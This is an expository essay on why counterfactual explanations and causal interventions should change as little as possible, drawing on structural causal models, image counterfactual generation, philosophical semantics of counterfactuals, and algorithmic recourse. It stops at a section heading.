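# Minimality in counterfactual explanations: why interventions should change as little as possible and how the change is measured

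## What a counterfactual is and how one is computed

A counterfactual is a statement about how an observed case would have turned out had one thing about it been different. Suppose someone writes a 3 on a form in thick strokes that lean to the right. If they had written an 8 instead, at the same moment and with the same pen, it would presumably also have had thick strokes leaning to the right. The observed 3 is the factual, and the imagined 8 is its counterfactual. A thin, upright 8 would still be an 8, but changing the digit doesn't require changing the pen or the slant. Under the minimality principle, a counterfactual should differ from the observed case no more than the supposed change requires.

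*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference and explainable AI use counterfactuals for different tasks. In causal inference, they specify the "if" and work out the "then". In explainable AI, the study of why predictive models give the outputs they do, they start with a chosen "then" and search for an "if" that would bring it about. In the paper's hiring example, the causal question is whether race affects an applicant's chance of an interview, while the explanation for a rejected applicant is that the model would have predicted an invitation had the résumé listed Python and AI.

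Both questions apply to the handwritten 3. The causal question is what image the writer would have produced had they meant to write an 8. The explanatory question is about a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, usually by giving every class a probability. If the classifier labels the image a 3, what altered image would it have labelled an 8? The images that answer these two questions may differ.

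### The causal counterfactual

Answering a causal question requires a view of what causes what. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue that in handwriting the class causes the image, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the movements that draw it. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes both this view and the opposite one, that the image causes the label. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) uses the second view. Its experiment treats a person's answer to "Does this image contain the digit '7'?" as an effect of the image, and trains a program to change digits just enough to flip the answer. The two views are compatible if "label" means the digit the writer intended in the first and the digit a reader sees in the second. The question about the same writer's 8 concerns the writer's intention, so there the class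 is the cause.

A structural causal model puts such a view into equations. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. For the digit,

image = f(digit, u).

Here u is the exogenous noise, which, despite its name, holds everything that makes this image differ from other images of a 3, such as slant, stroke width and the wobble of the hand. The models discussed here assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent.

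An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, as in do(digit = 8). It replaces that variable's equation with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes, and leaves every other equation unchanged. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention, as opposed to a soft one, which only alters how a variable depends on its causes.

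Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the exogenous noise from what happened. Action alters the model's equations to carry out the intervention. Prediction solves the altered equations using the inferred noise.

A model with two variables is enough to show the procedure. Let y = 2x + u, where u averages zero across all cases, and suppose one case has x = 1 and y = 5. What would y have been in that case if x had been 2?

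- Abduction: 5 = 2 · 1 + u, so u = 3.
- Action: set x = 2.
- Prediction: y = 2 · 2 + 3 = 7.

Someone who skipped abduction and drew fresh noise would get 4 on average, which is the mean of y when x is set to 2 in every case, not the counterfactual for the observed case. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) explains that an intervention alone describes a population and takes its noise from the general distribution, whereas a counterfactual describes one unit and keeps the noise of the observed datum. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, compares a counterfactual to replaying a game with the same die roll instead of rolling again.

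Holding u fixed keeps the answer about this case. The observed and counterfactual y are both 3 above what their x values alone would predict. The difference between holding u fixed and drawing fresh noise is clearest when the intervention changes nothing. If x is set to 1, the value it already had, the three steps return the observed y of 5. Fresh noise would return 2 on average, so y would seem to have changed even though x had not.

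This calculation depends on having the right equation, which data cannot always identify. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, point out that two models can agree on everything observable and still disagree on a counterfactual. In the small example, if u is as likely to take any value as its negative, a rival model could have y = 2x + u when x = 1 but y = 2x − u when x = 2. Both models produce the same distribution of y at each value of x, so no number of observations could distinguish them. Yet for the case with u = 3, changing x to 2 gives y = 4 − 3 = 1 in the rival model and 7 in the original. For single-number variables, Vishnubhatla and colleagues list assumptions that make the answer unique: a known causal graph, independent noise terms, and an outcome that moves strictly in one direction as its noise grows. The rival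 model breaks the last assumption, because y rises with u when x = 1 and falls with u when x = 2.

### The counterfactual explanation

Explaining a classifier with counterfactuals requires no model of the world. Shmueli and colleagues trace this kind of explanation to work by Martens and Provost on websites that a model had labelled as adult content, where the explanation listed words whose absence would have changed the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) generalized the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their opening example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

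To find such statements, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The squared term is the prediction loss. It falls to zero when the output reaches the target, and without it the best choice would be to change nothing. The distance term charges for every departure from x. Without it, any input that hit the target would do equally well.

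The weight λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance. In practice the procedure solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Take a model that outputs 2x, an original input of x = 1, a target of 4 and the plain distance |x − x′|. At λ = 0.1 the solution is to stay at x′ = 1, where the output is still 2. At λ = 1 the solution is x′ = 1.875, with an output of 3.75, and at λ = 10 it is 1.9875, with an output of 3.975. Later papers often put the weight on the distance instead. *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction loss plus λ times distance, so a larger λ there favours closeness. At any fixed setting the two versions are equivalent, with one weight the reciprocal of the other.

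The choice of d strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one student, with an earlier grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39.0 and a predicted result slightly above the mean, they searched for the closest inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. With an unscaled squared distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged at 38.4, because grades have a much narrower range and even large changes in them add little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread in the data. With that distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.0, which is easy to report to a person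 because only one feature changed.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this approach treats features as independent. Raising income in the counterfactual does not change any other feature, even one that would change with income in real life. They defend the simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and that an explanation can be useful without one.

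### Where minimality enters

In the causal task, minimality comes from what the procedure leaves unchanged. The intervention, which Pearl describes as a "minimal" modification of the model, replaces one equation with a constant and keeps the other equations and the inferred value of the noise. Variables that do not depend on the altered one therefore keep their observed values. Pearl contrasts this with David Lewis's account, which looks for the closest possible world in which the supposition holds. The difference between factual and counterfactual can still be large, because nothing in the task penalises it. If the equation had been y = 200x + u, the same step from x = 1 to x = 2 would have moved y from 203 to 403, and that would have been the correct counterfactual.

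In an explanation, by contrast, minimality is an explicit penalty imposed entirely by the distance term. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) states that in principle any image that changes the classification counts as a counterfactual explanation, and that its closeness to the original determines how good it is. For the handwritten 3, the closest such image may differ only by faint changes to scattered pixels, which make the classifier output "8" while a person still sees a 3. That image would be a poor answer to the question of what the writer would have produced.

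### Carrying the steps over to images

In y = 2x + u, the noise u is a single number, and subtracting 2x from y recovers it. No such formula exists for an image, so researchers fit the equation with neural networks and then need a way to invert it to recover the noise.

One way uses an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (its position in a latent space), and a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the list. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each latent coordinate, so each image corresponds to a distribution instead of a point. Training balances making the rebuilt image match the original against keeping these distributions near a common reference distribution, which keeps the space orderly enough to sample from. Counterfactual latent divergence, a minimality score introduced in 2022, measures how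 far apart two images lie by comparing their distributions.

Pawlowski and colleagues use a variational autoencoder for abduction. Their encoder infers the latent noise z from the image and its causes. The decoder then runs twice on the same z, once with the observed causes and once with the altered ones, and in the version used for their experiments the counterfactual is

new image = observed image + [decoder(z, new causes) − decoder(z, old causes)].

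The small example has the same structure, since 7 = 5 + (4 − 2). The counterfactual keeps fine detail from the observed image that the decoder cannot reproduce, because the procedure never removes it. An ordinary conditional generator would output only the decoder's version for the new causes, which is often blurry.

Diffusion models instead generate images by removing noise. Training adds increasing amounts of random noise to images until nothing of the picture is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise at every stage. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the estimated noise until an image emerges. Starting from fresh noise produces a new image, which corresponds to drawing a new u.

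Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, use such a model to compute counterfactuals for a causal model with two variables, a class and the image it causes. For abduction, they run the network in the noising direction with a deterministic rule, which turns the observed 3 into the static that would regenerate it. This static serves as u. They then denoise it, and at every step they use a classifier's gradient, the direction of change that most raises the probability of "8", to move the image towards an 8. A multiplier called the guidance scale sets the strength of this adjustment. They note that without abduction, nothing ensures that the result matches the original in the aspects the intervention should leave unchanged.

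The recovered noise is only approximately right. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) attributes the error to the deterministic rule, which assumes that the network's estimate stays constant across each step. The small errors accumulate and corrupt the inferred noise before any intervention takes place. Vishnubhatla and colleagues define abduction as inferring the noise of a stated causal model, whereas inversion only finds some latent state from which a generator reproduces the image. The two coincide when the generator is trained as part of the causal model. They may differ with an off-the-shelf image generator, so inversion alone does not guarantee that the causal model's noise has been recovered.

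Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared inversion, which recovers an image's noise, with a method that skips this step and shifts the image directly by the difference between the network's outputs under the new and old attributes. They tested both on brain scans, with an intervention that enlarged the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. Inversion produced 82.1% of the requested enlargement, and the direct method produced 46.8%. But inversion also altered the scans about twice as much before any intervention, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.0508, compared with 0.0223 for the direct method (zero means identical). Some of the difference between a factual image and its computed counterfactual can therefore come from recovering the noise rather than from the intervention.

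## Why a counterfactual should change as little as possible

Holding the exogenous noise fixed and penalising distance both build minimality into a method, but neither explains why minimality is desirable. The reasons given for it are based on what counterfactual sentences mean, when an outcome can be credited to one feature, and how causal systems tend to change. These reasons do not all support minimising the same thing.

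### The argument from meaning

In a 1929 footnote, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described two people who argue about "If p, will q?" while both are unsure about p. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis, a procedure now called the Ramsey test. Ramsey intended it only for cases where p is uncertain, because he thought that to someone certain that p is false, the question means nothing except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Counterfactuals, however, suppose something believed to be false. Adding "I struck the match" to a stock of knowledge that includes "I never struck the match" creates a contradiction, so some existing beliefs have to be given up. Later philosophers proposed giving up as few as possible.

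Robert Stalnaker turned this into an account of truth in 1968, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A, then C" is true if C holds in a world where A holds and which otherwise "differs minimally from the actual world", a formulation that Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, treat as the starting point of the field. David Lewis's version of 1973 ranks worlds by their closeness to the actual one. "If A, then C" is true if some world with both A and C is closer than every world with A but without C. (It is also true, trivially, if A is impossible.)

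Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties and even the absence of any closest world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives the standard examples. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they could both have been Italian or both French, and neither change seems smaller. If a one-inch line had been longer than an inch, no length would be the closest, because for every length above an inch there is a shorter one, still above an inch, that is closer to the actual length. Stalnaker replied that tiny differences in length usually don't count towards similarity. Both problems can arise in a search for counterfactual explanations. Two different edits to a loan application may be equally small, and if a lender approves only incomes strictly above £40,000, there is no smallest sufficient raise.

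The semantics of counterfactuals supports minimality. The truth of "if A, then C" depends only on worlds where A holds that differ from the actual world only in ways A requires. Anyone who wants to know what would have happened should therefore consider only those worlds. An image offered as a counterfactual depicts part of such a world, so it too should contain only the changes A requires.

The evidence for both premises is that adding to a supposition can make a counterfactual that seemed true seem false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example. I have a dry match in an ordinary room and never strike it. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true. "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" seems false. We need only three worlds to show how both judgements can be correct.

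| World | Do I strike the match? | Is there oxygen? | Does it light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | No | Yes | No |
| Near | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote | Yes | No | No |

I strike the match in both the near world and the remote one. The conditional "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true because the match lights in the near world, the closest world where I strike it. If we also suppose that there was no oxygen, the near world no longer fits the supposition. The remote world is then the closest one that does, and the match doesn't light there.

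If every world counted equally, "if A, then C" would require C in every world where A holds. The remote world would then make the plain conditional false, as would a world with a soaked match or a gale in the room, and hardly any everyday counterfactual would be true. Excluding all such worlds from the start would save the plain conditional but give the wrong result for the other one. Every world where I strike the match without oxygen is a world where I strike the match, so if the match lights whenever I strike it, it also lights whenever I strike it without oxygen.

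Some philosophers still defend a semantics of this kind, called strict. They point out that the order of the sentences matters. It sounds odd to say that the match would not have lit without oxygen and then add, "but if I had struck it, it would have lit". On their account, mentioning the airless room makes airless worlds relevant to the rest of the conversation. This explains the example without making a ranking of worlds part of the meaning of "if", but it leaves open which new worlds a supposition makes relevant. Including every airless world would include some where the match lights for a strange reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, several strict theorists therefore include only the most similar ones. These theorists still rely on minimal change, but as a rule of conversation.

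The argument from meaning shows that a counterfactual keeps much of the actual situation, but it does not settle which parts, so the meaning of "closest" remains unclear. We cannot suppose that the match was struck and keep every other fact. The match never lit, its head is unburnt and the room is dark, and keeping those facts would rule out the lighting. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947. He proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match, but he could define these only as facts that would still hold if the match had been struck, which is another counterfactual. Which facts are kept also depends on context. Quine's example imagines Julius Caesar commanding troops in the Korean War. A speaker discussing Caesar's brutality may say that he would have dropped atom bombs, while a speaker discussing his weaponry may say that he would have relied on catapults.

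### Nixon and the nuclear button

In 1973, Lewis first proposed that closeness between possible worlds is overall similarity in the ordinary sense. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a story in which President Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles but never presses it. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it, a wire fails and life goes on is far more like ours than a world where he presses it and the missiles destroy much of civilization. The world with the failed wire is therefore closer by Lewis's measure, which makes the conditional false.

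Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranked list of what matters, from most to least important:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give approximate similarity in particular facts little or no weight.

Suppose the laws and the past together determine everything that happens. In the war world, history matches ours exactly until shortly before the launch. Then a tiny violation of law, perhaps a few neurons firing in Nixon's brain, leads him to press the button, and the rest follows lawfully. The failed-wire world needs another small violation to break the wire. Its later history is still only approximately similar to ours, because pressing the button leaves traces, such as a fingerprint and a memory. Lewis's ranking therefore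 places the war world closer to ours. Restoring an exact match would take a large violation, because every trace would have to be erased. Avoiding violations altogether would require a past that differed from ours all the way back, which would lose the exact match before the button is pressed.

Lewis's ranking gives the right answer in the Nixon case but has trouble with a case about a coin. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, but it is true only if the coin still lands heads in the world where you bet. The coin lands after the two histories have diverged, so the result is one of the particular facts to which Lewis gives little or no weight. He admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Other critics complain that he chose the weights to fit the answers. Lewis accepted that method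 because he thought judgements about counterfactuals are the evidence for what closeness is, so any standard of similarity has to fit them.

A structural causal model handles both stories without the list. For Nixon, war happens if someone presses the button and the wire works. The intervention sets the press to "yes", the wire keeps its observed state because it does not depend on the press, and war follows. For the coin, you win if your bet matches the toss. Abduction recovers the noise that produced heads, and the bet does not affect that noise, so the coin lands heads again. The intervention works much like Lewis's small violation of law, since it interrupts the normal course of events at one point and lets the consequences follow. But the model gives these answers only if whoever builds it has already decided that the wire does not depend on the press. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy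 describes continuing disagreement over whether anyone can interpret such equations without relying on counterfactuals, so the model may still contain Goodman's circle.

Fine's case matters for generated images because it separates two meanings of "as little as possible". The world with a nuclear war is the right one, even though it differs enormously from ours. A method that minimized the total difference would instead select the world with the broken wire, in effect adding a fault to cancel the consequences of the supposition.

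In 2010, Michael Morreau used Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings to argue that there is no unproblematic way to combine similarities in separate respects into a single ranking of overall similarity. A numerical distance can avoid this result, but only by fixing how much a difference in one respect counts relative to a difference in another. Those weights can change the counterfactual, as they did for Wachter and colleagues' law student.

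### The two-switch experiment

Fine's objection depends on a judgement about which worlds are similar, and Lewis could reply by revising that judgement. In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) looked for a test that would apply however similarity is judged. They described a hallway with a light controlled by two switches, A and B, one at each end. The light is on whenever the switches are in the same position, both up or both down, and off otherwise. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on.

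Suppose people accept both "if switch A was down, the light would be off" and the same sentence about switch B. On a minimal-change semantics, the light is then off in the closest worlds where A is down and in the closest worlds where B is down. In any world where the switches are not both up, A or B is down. If one of the closest such worlds has A down, it must also be one of the closest worlds with A down, because any closer world with A down would also be one where the switches are not both up. The same reasoning applies to B. So, however closeness is measured, the light is off in all the closest worlds where the switches are not both up, and people should also accept "if the switches were not both up, the light would be off".

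Ciardelli and colleagues put this to participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw the wiring diagram and judged one target sentence as true, false or indeterminate. Each also judged a false control sentence, that the light would be off if both switches were down. The researchers excluded 38% of the 2,299 native speakers of American English, mostly for misjudging the control sentence, leaving 1,425.

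| Supposition | Outcome | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A down | Light off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| B down | Light off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| A or B down | Light off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| A and B not both up | Light off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| A and B not both up | Light on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

About two-thirds of people accepted each of the single-switch conditionals, but only 22% accepted the "not both up" conditional that follows from them. The "or" conditional also raises a puzzle about language. People accepted it three times as often as the "not both up" conditional, although "A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in exactly the same situations.

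Difficult wording does not seem to explain the drop. When Ciardelli and colleagues rewired the diagram so that the light was on only with both switches up, 85% of 116 participants accepted that the light would be off if the switches were not both up. Few people misread "not both up" as "both down", since that misreading would have made the final sentence in the table true, and few accepted it. In a separate check, 77% of 290 people agreed that the switches were "not both up" in a picture with A up and B down.

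Ciardelli and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals do not involve minimal change. They propose dividing the facts into a foreground, which the supposition calls into question, and a background, which stays fixed. Supposing that A is down puts A's position in the foreground, along with the state of the light, which depends on it. B's position is in the background, so B stays up and the light goes off. Supposing that the switches are not both up puts both positions in the foreground. Moving one switch is then no more favoured than moving both, so the light could be on or off.

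This proposal keeps more of minimality than the paper's conclusion suggests. Under it, everything that the supposition does not call into question still stays as it was by default. It drops only the preference for the smallest of several ways to make the supposition true. Some people may not apply even this default, since almost a third of participants called the single-switch conditionals indeterminate, although these are true if the other switch stays where it is.

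The replies disagree about how much of the semantics to abandon. Romoli and colleagues ran four experiments with a simpler scenario and added a task in which participants chose a picture to match the supposition. They reproduced the main effects but traced them to an explicit "not". Sentences with "not" drew different judgements from their positive counterparts even when they contained no "and" or "or", and a general dislike of negative sentences was too small to explain the difference. They therefore keep minimal change and propose that "not", like "or", brings several alternatives to mind, which depend partly on the question under discussion. The original study provides only weak evidence against this explanation. Replacing "down" with "not up" left the pattern largely intact, with 60% still accepting the "or" sentence, but the control sentence ruled out 72% of the responses in that check,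 leaving only 159.

Romoli and colleagues also discuss a follow-up by Katrin Schulz. In her version, A is up, B is down and the electricity is not working. Participants considered the supposition that the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. The switches are already not both up, so the smallest change restores the power without moving them, and the light stays off. Yet 59% of participants judged it false that the light would still be off. Romoli and colleagues argue that their account of "not" also covers this result.

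In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter accepts that the two-switch result is a problem for minimal change but argues that the causal replacement also makes wrong predictions. Lassiter sees a general difficulty for theories built on interventions, because the supposition often carries too little information.

In a later experiment that avoids explicit negation, *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals* (McHugh and Klochowicz, 2024) tested a rule called Reciprocity. If supposing X leads to Y, and supposing Y leads to X, then the two suppositions should have the same further consequences, because their closest worlds coincide. One scenario has two three-position switches, A and B, and a shaded area covering part of the circuit. The light is on if A is in the middle and B is up or in the middle. A is in the middle and B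 is down, so the light is off. Participants judged whether the light would be on if B were in the shaded area, and whether it would be on if both switches were in the shaded area. They also judged two sentences linking these suppositions, which, if both are true, make the suppositions equivalent under the rule.

Eighty native English speakers took part, and the analysis excluded two. Half of the participants accepted all the premises but rejected the conclusion in at least one of three scenarios. When participants accepted the premises, they rejected the conclusion 28% of the time on average. McHugh and Klochowicz argue that the foreground and background theory cannot explain this result either, and prefer an account based on what a sentence is about.

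These experiments count against minimal change as a full theory of how English speakers understand "if". They matter less for an intervention such as do(digit = 8), which specifies both the variable and its value and so leaves no choice like the one between moving one switch and moving two. That choice would return with a less specific question, such as what the writer would have produced if the digit had not been a 3. One could answer with the digit that needs the smallest change, but the switch results don't show that people would understand the question that way.

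### The argument from explanation

Changing as little as possible also helps show which event was responsible for an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock at a window and shatters it while Billy ties his shoes. The throw is to blame because the window would have stayed whole without it, whereas Suzy would still have thrown the rock and shattered the window if Billy had not tied his shoes. The encyclopedia uses the example to introduce Lewis's analysis of causation, which he developed from a remark of Hume's and in which one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The comparison works because it removes one event at a time. Removing both together would also have saved the window, but would not have shown which of them mattered.

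Crediting a changed outcome to a feature means claiming that changing that feature alone changes the outcome. An edit to the input that alters two features shows only that both changes together are enough to change the outcome. So an edit meant to credit one feature must leave the others unchanged.

For example, a model might refuse a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and two missed payments, but approve the application when it is edited to show an income of £45,000 and no missed payments. At least four rules would fit these two outcomes.

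| Possible rule for approval | Original | Both changed | Only income changed | Only payments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least £40,000 | Refused | Approved | Approved | Refused |
| No missed payments | Refused | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| Either one is enough | Refused | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Both are necessary | Refused | Approved | Refused | Refused |

The larger edit gives the same result in every row, so it cannot show whether income, payment history or both caused the rejection. The two single-feature edits together identify the rule. Even one of them helps. If changing income alone leads to approval, then income was enough, although a clean payment record might also have been enough.

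If a loan requires both a high enough income and no missed payments, an applicant who fails both conditions cannot get approved by changing only one. The smallest successful edit changes both features, and the two changes together produce the approval. The cause of the refusal is less clear, because either the low income or the missed payments would have been enough to block the loan. Removing just one would not have prevented the refusal, so by the simple counterfactual test neither is a cause. The same problem arises when two people throw rocks at a window, each hard enough to break it. Cases like these are among the reasons philosophers generally agree that the simple counterfactual analysis of causation needs refinement. Changing one feature at a time therefore gives good evidence about what an outcome depends on, but it does not always identify a cause.

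The argument also does not fully justify the distance term in a typical search. It is a reason to change few features, but not to keep each change small. If the payment record is left untouched, the decision can be attributed to income just as clearly when income is raised to £450,000 as when it is raised to £45,000. The smaller figure is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would be enough, but that is a separate reason, to do with advice. A search that penalises the total size of the edit may even prefer many slight changes to one large one, although attributing the decision to a feature requires changing few features.

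For images, the argument depends on choosing the right features to hold fixed. If an edit turns a thick 3 into a thin 8 and a program that grades handwriting raises its score, either the digit or the stroke width could be responsible. Keeping the strokes thick would separate the two, even though turning a 3 into an 8 alters many pixels. Individual pixels are not useful explanations for the higher score, so the features to hold fixed are those that could be rival explanations. The number of altered pixels may be a poor measure of how much those features changed.

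### The argument from causal sparsity

Sanchez and Tsaftaris base their case for minimality on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues (2021). As they quote it, small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" in the causal factorization, so such changes "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". Sanchez and Tsaftaris would prefer to check directly that variables unrelated to the intervention kept their values, but this requires the complete causal graph, which researchers rarely have.

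A causal factorization splits the joint probability of all the variables into one factor for each, giving its probability given its direct causes. For photographs of a room in which the furniture and the lighting are independent, it is

p(furniture, lighting, image) = p(furniture) · p(lighting) · p(image | furniture, lighting).

Suppose one collection of furniture photographs was taken at midday and another at dusk. The distribution of images differs between them, but only the distribution of lighting, p(lighting), has to differ among the factors that produce the images. The furniture is equally varied in both collections, and the same physics turns furniture and light into pictures. The hypothesis is that data sets usually differ in this way, with one or a few factors changing while the rest stay the same.

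Sanchez and Tsaftaris infer from this that an intervention "will not change many elements of the observed data", and so that a counterfactual should be close to the factual. The reasoning is that an intervention is a small shift, small shifts affect few causal factors, and a shift that affects few factors changes few elements of the data.

An intervention leaves the other variables' equations unchanged by definition, so extending the argument from shifts to interventions does not require the hypothesis that real-world shifts are usually sparse. That hypothesis is an empirical generalization about distributions, hedged with "tend" and "usually", and it cannot guarantee anything about a particular photograph.

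The argument fails at the step from factors to data. Suppose three surfaces reflect 20%, 50% and 80% of the light, and a camera records the light level multiplied by the reflectance. At a light level of 100, the pixel values are 20, 50 and 80. Abduction recovers the three reflectances, the intervention sets the light level to 50, and the counterfactual pixel values are 10, 25 and 40. Changing one causal factor has therefore changed every pixel. An image with values of 15, 40 and 70 would be closer to the original, but it would be the wrong counterfactual because no single light level could produce it from these surfaces.

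The gap is wider in Sanchez and Tsaftaris's own model of a class and its image, which factorizes as

p(class, image) = p(class) · p(image | class).

An intervention on the class replaces p(class) and leaves p(image | class), which generates the whole picture, unchanged. The model puts slant and stroke width in the image's noise instead of giving them their own factors, so a hypothesis about factors implies nothing about whether they stay the same. Abduction preserves them, to the extent that it works. Sanchez and Tsaftaris acknowledge the related limit that, with only two variables specified, intervening on the class means changing everything correlated with it in the data set.

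The inference becomes more plausible if "elements of the observed data" means causal factors instead of pixels. An 8 made from a 3 must then keep its slant and stroke width, however many pixels change. Sanchez and Tsaftaris move toward this reading. They reject pixel comparisons because an intervention may alter an image's structure while other factors stay the same, and they compare latent representations instead. This comparison measures what the hypothesis is about only if the latent coordinates correspond to causal factors, which is a further assumption about the encoder and is not part of the hypothesis.

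## What should be kept small: the intervention or its consequences

Halving the light on three surfaces changed every pixel of the photograph, although it changed only one causal factor, the light level. Whether this is a small change depends on whether we count the variables the intervention sets (one), measure how far it moves them (from 100 to 50), or add up all the differences between the factual and counterfactual cases, including every pixel. A method that keeps one of these quantities small can make another large.

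### The loan applicant

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender whose program approves a loan when salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000 and is refused. Reaching the threshold would take a $25,000 increase in salary alone or a $5,000 increase in savings alone, because each dollar of savings counts five times.

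Now suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 · salary + u. For this applicant, abduction gives u = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000, savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the score is 85,000 + 5 · 28,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Raising the salary to $100,000 instead would bring savings to $32,500 and the score to 262,500, far more than the lender requires.

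To have a salary of $100,000 and still only $25,000 in savings, the applicant would need two interventions, one to raise the salary and another to stop the savings from growing. Together they change only the salary, whereas the $10,000 raise is a single intervention that changes both salary and savings.

Karimi and colleagues measure the size of an action by dividing each change the applicant makes by the range of that feature and adding up the results. On this measure, finding $5,000 of extra savings is about twice as large a change as getting the raise. This implies that salaries have about four times the range of savings, so a four-dollar change in salary counts about the same as a one-dollar change in savings.

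| Plan | Variables set | New salary | New savings | Cost of the action | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise salary, hold savings still | 2 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Add to savings | 1 | $75,000 | $30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Raise salary, let savings follow | 1 | $85,000 | $28,000 | 2,500 | 5,500 |

A search for the nearest approved input chooses the extra savings, while a search for the cheapest action chooses the raise, even though the raise leaves the applicant further from the starting point. Karimi and colleagues state the search for the cheapest action as

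min over A: cost(A; x)

subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), x′ = S_A(S⁻¹(x)), x′ plausible and A feasible.

Here A is a set of interventions, x is the applicant's actual features and h is the lender's rule. S is the model's equations, which turn noise into observed values, and S_A is the same equations after the interventions. S⁻¹(x) recovers the applicant's noise, so the expression for x′ combines abduction, action and prediction. A plausible x′ is one that could realistically occur, and a feasible A is one the applicant can carry out, so it cannot include lowering their age. The cost function depends on A and x but not on x′, so the changes that follow from an intervention add nothing to its cost.

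The action that takes the least effort never takes more than the one suggested by the nearest input, provided that the latter is feasible and works, because the search considers both. To measure the difference in practice, Karimi and colleagues fitted linear equations to a German credit data set. One high-risk customer was a 32-year-old man with a $1,938 loan to repay over 24 months. The nearest low-risk input was the same man at 38. The action that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, for which the equations gave a repayment period of 22 months. This sets two variables instead of one, but by their cost function it takes 42% less effort than waiting six years. Across 50 such customers, the actions suggested by nearest inputs took 39% more effort on average when the lender's model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

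These savings depend on the equations being right. If the applicant in the first example saved only 10% of the raise, a salary of $85,000 would bring savings of $26,000 and a score of 215,000, and the applicant would be refused again. A salary of $100,000 would be enough at any saving rate, as long as savings did not fall. This supports Wachter and colleagues' defence of explanations that need no causal model. But ignoring consequences can also make advice fail. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better crop yield there. Every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may cancel the benefit.

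An action also need not cut a variable off from its causes. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to $80,000 and needs savings of $29,000 to qualify for the loan, $4,000 more than before. If the applicant keeps saving as usual, the raise adds $1,500 to savings, and family has to lend only the other $2,500. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention. They point out that some actions can only be additive. For example, an insulin injection does not switch off the body's own regulation of insulin.

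### Legitimate downstream change

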